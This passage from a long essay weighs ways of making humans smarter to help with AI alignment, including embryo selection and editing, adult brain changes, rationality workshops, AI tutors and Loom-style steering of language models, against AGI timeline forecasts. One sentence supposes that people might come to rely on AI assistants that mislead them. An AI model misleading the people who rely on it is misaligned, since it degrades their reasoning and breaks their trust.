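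Critics concentrated on these two problems and on the patient's age. One commenter thought choosing and making the edits was relatively easy but delivery inside a living brain was very hard. The commenter expected proving the idea in mice to take 10 to 20 years and perhaps $5–10 million, and worried that even this was too optimistic. Another reader said the proposal was three or four impossibilities away, and that its supporters should first show that edits can make an animal embryo smarter. A later reviewer admired the ambition but doubted the central premise, because most of what makes an adult brain intelligent happens during development.

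Denecke and Korpan had already replied to the last point. They noted that about 84 per cent of genes are active somewhere in the adult brain, and that gene therapy has cured adults of sickle-cell disease. This shows that editing an adult's genes can have an effect, but not that it can raise intelligence. Sickle-cell disease comes from one faulty gene in blood cells that the body constantly replaces, whereas an adult brain is already wired. A gene that helped connect two brain regions in childhood no longer has that role in an adult. The assumption that half the effect survives is a guess, and if only a tenth did, the estimated gain would fall from six points to about one.

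They gave themselves a 10 per cent chance of having something ready for human tests within five years, by the end of 2028. TsviBT puts an optimistic ceiling on the method at 2 or 3 SD. Only the top of that range would meet TsviBT's cutoff of 2.5 SD for strong augmentation, and the ceiling is based on the same kind of guesswork.

Other biological proposals for adults include reactivating the signals that make a child's brain so good at learning, and growing more than 100 million neurons in a dish and transplanting them. *Overview of some biotech based adult intelligence* (2025) covers what to change in the brain, but not how to change it. What to change is the harder question for these proposals because, unlike genetic methods, they have no large body of human data to copy from. Adults may lose old memories and settled skills if their brains become as changeable as a child's.

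### Strong methods against weak ones

Although strong methods are difficult to develop, TsviBT argues against starting with weak ones, which add less than one standard deviation. He has two main reasons. He thinks the benefits of intelligence increase steeply, so that going from an IQ of 130 to 160 does more for the world than going from 100 to 130. He also thinks weak methods are not much easier to develop.

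The first reason depends on how rare very high IQs are. If a tenth of the population used a method that added half a standard deviation to their IQs, the number of people above 160 would rise by a factor of about 1.6. If one person in a hundred used a method that added three standard deviations, that number would rise about fiftyfold. TsviBT concludes that, very roughly, a weak method must reach a hundred times as many people to have the same effect at the top. The arithmetic is correct, but it matters only if the world is short of the very cleverest people in particular. TsviBT offers no evidence that benefits rise steeply with intelligence, and he marks the claim "citation needed".

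His second, more original reason is that the hard part of augmentation is finding out what raises general intelligence, as opposed to alertness or practice at taking tests. Anyone who has found that out can probably push the same method further. For example, the scores that make embryo selection work a little would also guide editing or iterated selection, which could work a lot better. Stimulants, by contrast, help tired people, but doubling the dose doesn't double the benefit, and they offer no route to a stronger method.

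Weak methods are also hard to study. Their effects are small and differ between people, and people who take an IQ test repeatedly get better at it. An amateur who tries a new supplement for a month will have trouble telling whether a three-point gain came from the supplement or from practice, expectation or a good night's sleep.

TsviBT makes exceptions for measures that already work, such as removing lead and adding iodine to salt. He also concedes that a weak method for adults could help researchers developing a strong one, and that a convincing weak method might attract money to the whole field. The last point could be important because strong methods have attracted little money.

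### Companies and money in 2025 and 2026

Companies now openly sell embryo selection for intelligence. In December 2026, CBS News reported in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* that Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits including height, eye colour and intelligence. The service costs $9,999.

Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported in November that Nucleus's model projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos. This is probably the gap between the highest and the lowest. If so, the highest is only about 7 points above the average embryo, which is the fair comparison for parents who would otherwise have picked at random. Even a 7-point gain would require a score that explains about 19 per cent of the variance within families, well above Gusev's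 ceiling of 14 per cent. Either the model is better than sibling studies suggest is possible, or it overstates the gain that parents are paying for.

Demand for embryo screening may grow. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which 61 per cent of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. Asked in general terms, people preferred screening for disease. But when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. Participants only had to answer a questionnaire, whereas real parents must go through IVF, so this is better evidence that people would use the information if they had it than that they would seek it out.

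Editing companies have struggled more. According to 凤凰网, the Financial Times reported in October that two American start-ups had closed within a year. Denecke's company, Bootstrap Bio, shut at the end of 2025 because it could not raise more money. The other, Manhattan Genomics, dissolved after its founders quarrelled over where to operate. Neither had announced a scientific breakthrough.

Other companies are still pursuing embryo editing. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, raised nearly $30 million in 2025 from investors including Sam Altman, his husband, and Brian Armstrong, who heads the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Nucleus is paying for academic research on editing eggs, sperm and embryos, and hopes to sell the technology eventually. In March 2026 Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started Origin Genomics, which wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing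 genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

All these editing companies say their first goal is to prevent inherited disease, which usually takes one edit. Work on single edits should improve safety testing and might make the public more comfortable with gene editing. But it won't by itself show how to make hundreds of edits or restore the chemical marks, and no company has an obvious commercial reason to work on those problems before it can sell single edits.

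The law is another obstacle. Denecke and Korpan explain that a clause in the annual American budget law stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to edit embryos for pregnancy. They count more than a dozen countries with no ban and five, including Italy and the United Arab Emirates, whose bans have exceptions, mostly for health. A company could go abroad, but one that wants large investors and respected scientists would find this difficult.

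### Do the scores hold at the extremes?

Even if the biology worked perfectly, the predicted gains could be wrong, because they depend on small effects continuing to add up far beyond the range of the data. Denecke and Korpan's model contains enough variants for a predicted IQ of about 900. They don't believe such a person is possible, and compare the idea to reaching the moon by climbing a very tall ladder. The practical question is how large the gains can get before the effects stop adding up.

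A critic with a background in data science pointed out that about 95 per cent of people have IQs between 70 and 130. A model can fit people in that range very well and still be wrong about someone at 185, a score only about 60 people in the world would reach if IQ follows a bell curve. Ordinary statistical tests can't detect the error because there are almost no data for scores that high. Denecke agreed that this needed more work, and thought better IQ tests might let researchers check predictions up to about 150 or 170.

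He and Korpan also corrected two mistakes in their model after publication, which raised the estimated gain for 500 edits from about 50 points to about 85. They deserve credit for publishing the correction, but parents and governments should not yet rely on an estimate that changed this much when they fixed errors in the model.

Some evidence suggests that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up at the extremes. The former basketball player Shawn Bradley is about 7 standard deviations taller than average and has no hormonal disease, and his genome contains an exceptionally large number of common variants that increase height. Breeders have also made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by combining existing variants. These cases make it plausible that intelligence could go past the present human range. However, researchers studied Bradley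 because he was both very tall and free of such a disease, and breeders had many generations in which to discard birds that went wrong. Modern meat chickens are also unhealthy. Denecke and Korpan answer that breeders care about the birds' health only as far as it affects productivity, but this makes the chickens evidence about what selection can change, not about whether it is safe.

A reader of *How to Make Superbabies* asked what would happen if individually harmless variants combined to produce someone who could multiply twelve-digit numbers but not tie their shoes. Such interactions seem to be small within the normal range, but this is only partly reassuring, because a child with 500 edits would have a combination that nobody has ever had.

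Editing also has a problem that selection largely avoids. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants are usually passed on together. In *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, Gusev gives this as one reason why most genetic associations are not causal. A variant may be more common among clever people only because it lies beside one that affects intelligence. Parents who select an embryo get the whole stretch, including the causal variant, but an editor who changes one letter may change the wrong one and achieve nothing. The data scientist guessed that two-thirds of the estimated effects are not causal, which would reduce a predicted gain of 50 points to about 17, although Denecke and Korpan's model already allows for some of this uncertainty.

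Gusev points to an analysis of British data in which variants associated with higher IQ in children tended to be associated with lower IQ in the family when parents carried them but did not pass them on. The correlation between the two effects was −0.59. An unidentified bias in the scores is a more likely explanation than the same variants making children clever and parents bad at raising clever children. If so, the scores are a poor basis for making larger genetic changes than anyone has ever made to a human being.

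### Effects on other traits

Many variants affect more than one trait. Denecke and Korpan found that most genetic correlations between common diseases were between 0 and 5 per cent, and most of the rest were positive, so reducing one risk usually reduces others slightly. They make an exception for the immune system, because some variants that cause autoimmune disease today protected people from the plague, and a generation without them might be vulnerable to the next plague. They would therefore reduce autoimmune risks only moderately and keep the population genetically diverse.

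A small correlation between the polygenic scores for IQ and a disease does little harm when selection is weak, but its effect grows with the strength of selection. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the IQ score by about 1.1 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.05, the disease risk score rises by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is too small to notice. Raising the IQ score by 10 standard deviations would raise the risk score by half a standard deviation. For a disease that affects 1 per cent of people, that could increase the risk to as much as 3.4 per cent.

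Geneticists can correct for this by selecting against the disease at the same time, as Denecke and Korpan propose. But this approach only works for traits that researchers have measured in large numbers of people. They have good data on diabetes but very little on kindness, patience or the ability to admit a mistake, which parents would care about as much as IQ.

Denecke and Korpan would keep the first enhanced children roughly within the range of natural human variation. TsviBT sets a higher limit of 7 SD, citing unknown risks as his reason for not going further. A cautious first generation would perhaps stop at an IQ of around 160, since enough people live at that level to show that such minds can be healthy. The 7 SD that TsviBT thinks alignment requires would then have to wait for a second generation, and even the first would take about two decades to grow up.

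### Consent, pressure and the charge of eugenics

A child can't consent to having its genome edited. TsviBT lists this as a disadvantage compared with methods for adults, but replies that parents could also choose variants for exceptional health and sanity. Many defenders add that no child consents to its genome, since chance and the parents' choice of each other determine it.

This answer works well for embryo selection, where each embryo could have resulted from the same couple without any technology, but it is weaker for heavy editing. The first children edited this way would be subjects in an experiment they could never leave, and they might pass its effects to their own children. Medical ethics allows parents to accept risks for a child who is ill, which is one reason to begin with serious inherited diseases. It is much harder to justify the same risks for a healthy embryo when part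 of the aim is that the child may one day solve alignment, which the child may not want to work on.

Parents may not feel free either. Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that companies such as Herasight, another embryo-screening start-up, press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Nucleus tells customers to "have your best baby". Once screening is common, couples who decline it may feel that they have let their child down. D'Agostino (2026) notes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible advantage that others can't afford. Parents feel similar pressure about schools and tutors, and few people would ban tutoring. But a tutor teaches a child who already exists, whereas a child chosen for a high score may grow up knowing what the parents paid for. At least one other advocate of genetic methods dislikes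 the word "superbabies" because it makes children sound like products.

The most serious objection to genetic enhancement is that it is eugenics. In the twentieth century, governments sterilised hundreds of thousands of people they considered unfit, and Nazi Germany went on to murder disabled people. *The effective altruist case for using genetic enhancement* replies that voluntary choices by parents are morally nothing like those crimes, and that people who want to ban the technology are the ones proposing coercion in reproduction. It is right that coercion was the worst part of the old eugenics, but its argument about bans is hasty. Governments also forbid parents to do many other things to their children, and safety rules for IVF clinics are not considered eugenics.

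The old eugenics movement was wrong not only to coerce people but also to rank them by worth and treat some lives as mistakes. A voluntary market could encourage the same attitude, and disabled people have reason to worry about that. Advocates can reasonably say that wanting a child to be healthy doesn't imply contempt for people who are ill, just as vaccinating against polio doesn't insult people who had it. This defence is weaker when the trait is intelligence and the advocates describe it as the source of nearly everything good.

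In the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, makes the broader accusation that Yudkowsky and Soares warn of human extinction while hoping that superior digital beings will eventually replace our species. Torres calls this "digital eugenics" and cites remarks Yudkowsky made in interviews. Yudkowsky said he would mind being replaced by another organism only if it was not better. He also said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to bring about superintelligences that care about each other and enjoy life.

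Yudkowsky added that this is not the choice people face, as Torres acknowledges. In another conversation, Yudkowsky said he could see the case for letting existing people keep their present minds if they want to. His remarks show that he cares more about what future minds are like than about whether they are human. Torres reads them as indifference to the people alive now, which they don't show. The charge also has little to do with embryo selection, which produces ordinary humans.

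Yudkowsky wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have transhuman ones, and compared it to deliberately having "a very crippled child". The main defence of genetic augmentation against the charge of eugenics is that parents would remain free to choose. But if advocates come to believe that declining enhancement harms a child, they will have a reason to limit that freedom, as governments already do when parents refuse a blood transfusion for a child who needs one.

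## Rationality training, thinking tools and AI assistants

Training, software and AI assistants need no surgery, and anything they add to human ability is available now, whereas a child with an engineered genome would need about twenty years to become a researcher. TsviBT thinks they add very little. His overview of augmentation methods lists suggestions that readers might make, and he answers the suggestion of large language models with just "no".

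A tool counts as augmentation if its user ends up thinking better. Google once ran an online game in which pairs of strangers had 90 seconds to label as many pictures as they could. The labels made Google's image search more intelligent, but the players learned little. Engelbart instead wanted a machine that made its user more capable, even if the machine itself was quite stupid.

A rough way to test a tool's effect on people is to take it away after they have used it. If they did better with the tool and do no worse without it than before they had it, it has extended what they can do. If they now do better without it than before, they have also learned something, and if they do worse, they have lost a skill.

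How much this test matters depends on why one wants smarter people. If the goal is to cure a disease, all that matters is what a researcher can do with every tool available. But to someone who values understanding for its own sake, a correct answer that the user can't follow is worth little. AI safety needs some of both results and understanding. People who must decide whether an AI's alignment proposal is sound need judgement that doesn't come from the same AI.

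### What rationality workshops changed

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit with close ties to LessWrong, has taught habits of thought in four-day workshops. One such habit is to spend five minutes by the clock trying to solve an important problem as soon as one notices it. Keys, in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, compared surveys that participants filled in about a week before a workshop and about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. The table gives some of the changes in SD, where 0.3 would take an average participant from the 50th to the 62nd percentile:

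| Measure | Change after about a year |
|---|---|
| Planning projects well and finishing them | 0.45 |
| Finding that emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 |
| How often people find a useful new technique | 0.34 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| A reasoning puzzle | 0.19 (could be chance) |
| Income | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Hours of productive work | −0.10 (could be chance) |

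Participants were apparently happier and better organised a year later, but nearly all these measures are self-reports, and the workshop had taught people which answers to see as good. Keys makes this point about planning for obstacles, which is part of the measure that improved most.

There was also no control group. Keys argues that the gains don't come from ordinary maturing, because people in their twenties don't usually become happier from one year to the next, and participants who waited longer for the second survey hadn't improved more. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that people sign up for a workshop when they are about to change anyway. If the 61 people who dropped out gained nothing, every figure would shrink by about a third.

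The results on reasoning are the most relevant to augmentation but the least informative. One test was a puzzle in which Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but many people say that nobody can tell. Keys gave the puzzle to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody could remember the answer from an earlier test. In the first group 34 per cent got it right, and in the second 43 per cent did. With about 60 people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Keys also looked for three well-known biases but could not detect them among the participants even before the workshop. The study therefore leaves open whether CFAR improved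 anyone's reasoning.

Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, later wrote in *Comment reply* that the centre made less progress than one might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps people with hard problems such as AI risk. Her explanation, which she calls guesswork, is that instructors kept the techniques that students liked and that seemed to change them, and seldom checked whether a technique helped anyone solve a problem in the outside world.

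Salamon's example is "internal double crux", an exercise in which people argue with themselves until their gut feelings and their explicit beliefs agree. She designed it to improve reasoning, but it became prominent in some workshops largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. One man who had burned out on AI safety work used it to settle his doubts about going back, and about a year later he burned out again. Salamon now suspects that people often used the exercise to convince themselves of something they already wanted to believe. Yudkowsky and Soares want augmented researchers to be good at avoiding this kind of self-persuasion.

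### Why methods of thinking are hard to pass on

If thinking is neither visible nor understood, as TsviBT objects, we should expect such disappointments. A teacher can't find a fault in a student's reasoning the way a programmer finds one in code. A technique that works for its inventor may also depend on the inventor's temperament, colleagues or subject, which others don't acquire by learning the technique. The technique also competes with ideas that pull people in the wrong direction, which limits how fast people can learn it, how many do, how much energy they give it and how long it lasts.

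CFAR's history fits this account well, but some methods of thinking have spread to almost everyone. Children worldwide learn to multiply with decimal numerals, and a mathematical proof that convinces people in Brazil will convince people in Japan. TsviBT himself lists proof, the text editor and git (a program that lets thousands of people work on the same code) as supports for thinking.

Much of the work in each of these successes probably happens on paper or on a screen, where other people can check it. If so, his objection counts more against training than against notation and software. He could still reply that people have had writing and algebra for centuries and have not solved alignment with them.

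### Tools that people absorb

Carter and Nielsen make a more ambitious case for software in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*. They distinguish between asking a computer for an answer and using it to acquire a new way of thinking. People already think with other people's inventions, such as words, maps and graphs. In 1637 Descartes showed how to express geometry as algebra, which let mathematicians have ideas in both subjects that they couldn't have had before.

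New ways of thinking often look strange at first. Richard Feynman baffled other physicists when he presented his diagrams of particle interactions in 1948, while a rival who used more conventional algebra succeeded. The two methods were mathematically equivalent, but physicists eventually found the diagrams more powerful. Carter and Nielsen conclude that software that is immediately easy to use may teach its users little.

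Their main example is a tool for designing typefaces. They started with a neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts, which can describe an image of a letter with 40 numbers instead of 4,096 pixels. To make a font bolder, the tool calculates

new font = old font + *k* × (average of some bold fonts − average of some ordinary fonts),

where each font is a list of 40 numbers and *k* sets the strength of the effect. The result is better than thickening every line, because the network has picked up some of the habits of professional designers. As a capital A gets bolder, for instance, its crossbar moves down, which keeps the space above it open. Someone who uses the tool for long enough might start to see letters as a designer does.

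Carter and Nielsen don't test whether tools help people to think in new ways, a question they describe as subjective and difficult to measure. Better evidence comes from the board game Go. Shin and colleagues (2023) rated 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021, and found that their quality rose markedly after AI surpassed the best humans in 2016. The players had no AI help during these games, so they must have learned something from studying with it. Part of the improvement may come from memorised openings, but the players also tried more new moves.

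Carter and Nielsen add that changing how people think would be "a valuable end" even if machines surpassed humans at everything, since people enjoy learning chess even though computers play it better. Tools that change how people think therefore fit the argument that augmentation is valuable in itself, unlike tools that only deliver answers.

### Steering a language model

Some alignment researchers have tried to get a similar partnership from language models. *Cyborgism*, a 2023 LessWrong post, proposes speeding up alignment research without building autonomous agents. It uses language models before they are trained to be helpful assistants, when they simply continue whatever text they are given. Such a model often loses track of its subject and repeats itself, but it has wide knowledge and can produce any number of different continuations. The human supplies the goals and long-term memory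 it lacks.

The plan's main tool is Loom, a program that displays the model's text as a branching tree. The user has the model write several continuations of a passage, keeps the promising ones and branches again from any point. With practice, people learn to predict where an opening will lead. Although the model writes every word, a user who picks one of three continuations at each of ten steps is choosing one text out of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which is a selection of nearly 16 bits in Ashby's sense.

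In this plan the human is supposed to be "the only one steering". It is hard to know whether that is true in practice, because the user can choose only among options the model has produced, and reading thousands of them could change the user's idea of what is promising. The evidence that the method works is mostly anecdotal, by the post's own account. AI companies have instead built agents that carry out research tasks alone. Nicholas Kees Dupuis, who co-wrote the post, now develops Nexus, a discussion platform meant to help groups reason better.

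### When a human partner stops helping

In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. They beat grandmasters who also had computers, apparently because they were better at deciding which program to trust in which position. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, popularized the result as evidence that a good way of working with machines could matter more than a strong player or a strong program.

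This advantage has largely disappeared, because a player who overrules one of today's best programs is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly all top-level games end in draws.

A simple calculation shows why a partner who once helped can become a burden. Suppose that a machine makes 1,000 decisions and a person reviews them, correcting half of the mistakes but also wrongly overruling 2 per cent of the correct decisions:

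| Machine's mistakes | Mistakes the person corrects | Mistakes the person adds | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 16 | 116 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The person's skill is the same in both rows. Their review reduces the weaker machine's mistakes by two-fifths but increases the stronger machine's by half. Reviewers could avoid this increase by overruling the machine less often as it improves, if they knew how good it was.

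Experiments outside chess show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to gain when the human was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was. Teams also did better at creating things than at making decisions. These experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier. Since the AI is now the stronger partner in many more tasks, human help probably adds less today.

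People also misjudge how much a tool helps them. In early 2025 METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well, and let them use AI on a random half. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about relying on users' own reports, including those of people who have attended a rationality workshop.

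### Lost skills and AI tutors

Using AI can also leave people less able to manage without it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students mathematics practice problems. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the problems than students without it, but 17 per cent worse on an exam taken unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

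Experts may also lose skills by relying on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started to use AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it, but in only 22 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so the patients or the workload may have changed as well.

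AI tutors are meant to do the opposite and leave students with more ability of their own. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 gave very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial that Google ran in Sierra Leone with its Gemini model. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning site Khan Academy, in Tennessee. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied undergraduates at a large American university:

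| Place | Participants | How they got the tutor | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 students in 48 classes | In lessons that teachers planned around it, for eight weeks | +0.26 SD in mathematics |
| Tennessee | Low-scoring students in 18 middle schools | One click away during daily remedial practice, for two years | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year in mathematics |
| US university | 2,379 students and 30 instructors | As part of the course | −0.37 SD in final grades |

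The gain in Sierra Leone would move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile, but its size is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49 SD. An outside firm wrote and gave the tests, which matters because Google was testing its own product. Teachers in the comparison classes received the same training, so the training doesn't explain the difference. Stronger students gained much more. By the trial's estimates, a student who started one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below would gain about 0.06 SD.

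In Tennessee the gains were about what students get from Khan Academy without any AI. The median student messaged the AI tutor on only a third of practice days, and asked for help in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5 per cent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial is therefore much better evidence of what happens when a school offers a tutor than of what the tutor can do for someone who wants to learn. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is "ready to go" for a "keen, engaged student".

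The university's result is the most worrying and the hardest to interpret. Students with the tutor were much less active in the course's online system, by 0.90 SD. Some may have stopped doing useful work, but others may have moved their studying from the course pages to the tutor. The fall in grades comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses, the fall was 0.29 SD, with weaker statistical support. Grades also depend partly on who does the marking. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, calls the study important but treats the headline result as open to question.

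How people use a tutor seems to matter more than whether they have one. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains in a trial with 7,200 students in 55 classes, where instructors designed their own AI aids. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that AI tutoring helped 334 university students prepare for an exam without making them read less. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones.

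Human tutors can also work with AI. Google's *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial with 165 students in which expert tutors checked every message an AI drafted and could rewrite it. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students in these sessions did at least as well as students whose tutors worked alone.

None of this is close to strong augmentation. A gain of 0.26 SD would be about 4 points on the IQ scale, but a mathematics test measures what students have just been taught, not general problem-solving ability. But averages for schoolchildren may be a poor guide to the effect on alignment researchers, who are already the kind of keen student that benefits most. A researcher who can learn a new branch of mathematics in a month instead of a year is more capable in a way that matters, even if an IQ test would not show it.

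### Better reasoning for everyone

A newer programme, "AI for human reasoning", aims to improve the reasoning of institutions and the public as well as individuals. People who work on it, including fellows of the nonprofit Future of Life Foundation, first ask which kinds of reasoning people do badly, from noticing a problem to acting on it together, rather than what an AI agent could do for its user. They then ask what software might help. They would start with simple improvements that existing technology allows, because they expect genetic engineering and brain implants to arrive too late.

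*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, makes a strategic case for this work. It compares several orders in which AI might change the world. AI might have modest effects until a sudden breakthrough produces superintelligence, it might first transform the economy, or it might first change how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. In the last case, governments would understand their situation better when AGI arrived, and large-scale agreements that now seem hopeless might become possible. Forethought thinks people can influence the order by investing more in some technologies than in others, though it is more confident that the order matters than about what it will be.

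If institutions rather than individual ability are the obstacle to safe AI, this programme addresses the problem more directly than genetics does. Software can also reach people quickly. TsviBT thinks a weak method needs roughly a hundred times as many users as a strong one to match its effect at the top of the range, and a popular program could easily have that many times the users of a strong genetic method. But his estimate assumed that the weak method raises general intelligence by half an SD, and no trial has shown that software does this. A year after Forethought's essay, AI has proved famous theorems, but nobody has shown a comparable improvement in how governments make decisions.

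The same tools could also do harm. Software that helps citizens coordinate would also help a cartel. A group that can forecast better than its rivals could turn this advantage into money and influence, use them to get more computing power, and forecast better still. People might also come to rely on assistants that mislead them, and so reason worse than before.

### Do better tools speed up AI?

Tools for thinking can help people who build more powerful AI as easily as people who want to make it safe. *Cyborgism* identifies this as the weakest part of its plan. It considers avoiding public demonstrations and making tools that take a lot of practice to use, but expects that the more useful the tools were, the less these barriers would work. The plan therefore allows for keeping some tools secret or abandoning the project. *Cyborgism* also warns that a record of how a skilled person steers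 a model is good training data for a model that steers itself, and that there would always be a temptation to use it.

Carter and Nielsen were more hopeful. In 2017 they imagined a "virtuous feedback cycle" in which AI gives people new ways of thinking, which they then use to build better AI, though they called this extremely speculative. Something partly like this now happens at OpenAI, where researchers use the company's agents to build the agents' successors, but the agents mostly do the researchers' work instead of changing how the researchers think.

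The risk varies greatly between tools. A workshop on planning or a better notation for proofs would do little for AI companies in particular. An assistant that writes and tests code helps them directly, because so much of their work is code and experiments with measurable results. Forethought responds by favouring technologies well away from the path to superintelligence, such as software for large-scale deliberation. But much of this software would probably run on a leading company's model, so its users would help fund that company's next model.

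## Is there enough time?

Smarter people can help make AI safe only if they are working on it before somebody builds a dangerous AI. But the methods that might provide strong augmentation need years of research, and the genetic ones also require waiting for children to grow up.

### How long each method would take

TsviBT answers this worry in a 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI is coming too soon for genetic methods to help. The waits below are mostly his rough estimates:

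| Method | What still has to happen | Wait for augmented researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, training and AI assistants | Someone shows a large gain in general ability | None, but the gains so far are small |
| Embryo selection | The child grows up | 15 to 20 years, for a few IQ points |
| Stronger genetic methods | Biologists learn to make healthy babies from heavily selected or edited cells, and the children grow up | 15 to 20 years after the technology exists |
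| Changes to adult brains | Researchers find out what makes an adult smarter | Decades, without a huge project |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Engineers increase the number of electrodes tenfold several times, perhaps taking years each time | Decades, without a huge project |
| Brain emulation | Scientists learn to scan and simulate a human brain | Longer than for stronger genetic methods |

If the first strongly enhanced children were born in 2036, which seems optimistic, they would start work as researchers in about 2056 and would still have to solve alignment after that.

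TsviBT argues that methods for adults would be no faster, even though adults have already grown up, because nobody knows what to change and finding out would be slow. Altering a volunteer's brain may yield only one data point after a year. Researchers can use animals only to check safety, because they have no measure of animal intelligence that carries over well to humans. Ten rounds of experiments at two years each would take 20 years, about as long as a child takes to grow up.

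He would probably leave genetics to join an effort to augment adults on the scale of the Manhattan Project. His comparison is reasonable, but he underrates how soon adult methods could help. If an early experiment happened to work, trained scientists could benefit almost at once, whereas genetically enhanced children would still have to grow up, however lucky the research.

### What forecasters expect

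The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects very little time. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A child conceived today would be born in about September 2027, and the update gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before the end of that year.

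As recently as August, the group's most bullish member had given a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast depends heavily on an uncertain number. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made errors. Even so, several of their simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

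Forecasts from earlier in the year gave much later dates. As of February, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May in which the median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it came by then, expected it in 2050. The panel defines AGI strictly, as AI that beats 90 per cent of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI could become dangerous well before it met that standard.

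The later forecasts are probably outdated. The panel's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts had underestimated progress over the past 18 months, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated it even more. This is a reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel did, though underestimating 18 months of progress doesn't prove that someone is wrong about 2050.

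TsviBT thinks nobody should be more than about 80 per cent sure that AGI will arrive within 15 years. He argues that current AI gets most of its abilities by copying skills recorded in human data, needs far more examples than people do, and is worse at producing good new concepts. He also expects AI to speed up coding more than the research that matters most. Epoch's test supports his view, since AI models failed to match a recent training method devised by humans. But AI has since settled mathematical questions that no human had solved, so copying can't explain all its abilities. His 80 per cent limit now looks too low, though complete certainty would also be unreasonable.

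The deadline might also come later than the arrival of AGI. A reader of the FAQ expected that AI would soon be able to build its own successors, but that the process would be slow because it would have to train a new model to learn each difficult new skill. If so, humans might have many years between the first AGI and a superintelligence.

### What ten years' gain is worth

TsviBT concedes that genetic methods are almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. But since nobody knows when it will arrive, he thinks getting augmented people sooner still reduces the risk. Suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any given year if it hasn't already, and that the median wait is *m* years. Then

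chance of no AGI after *t* years = 0.5^(*t*/*m*).

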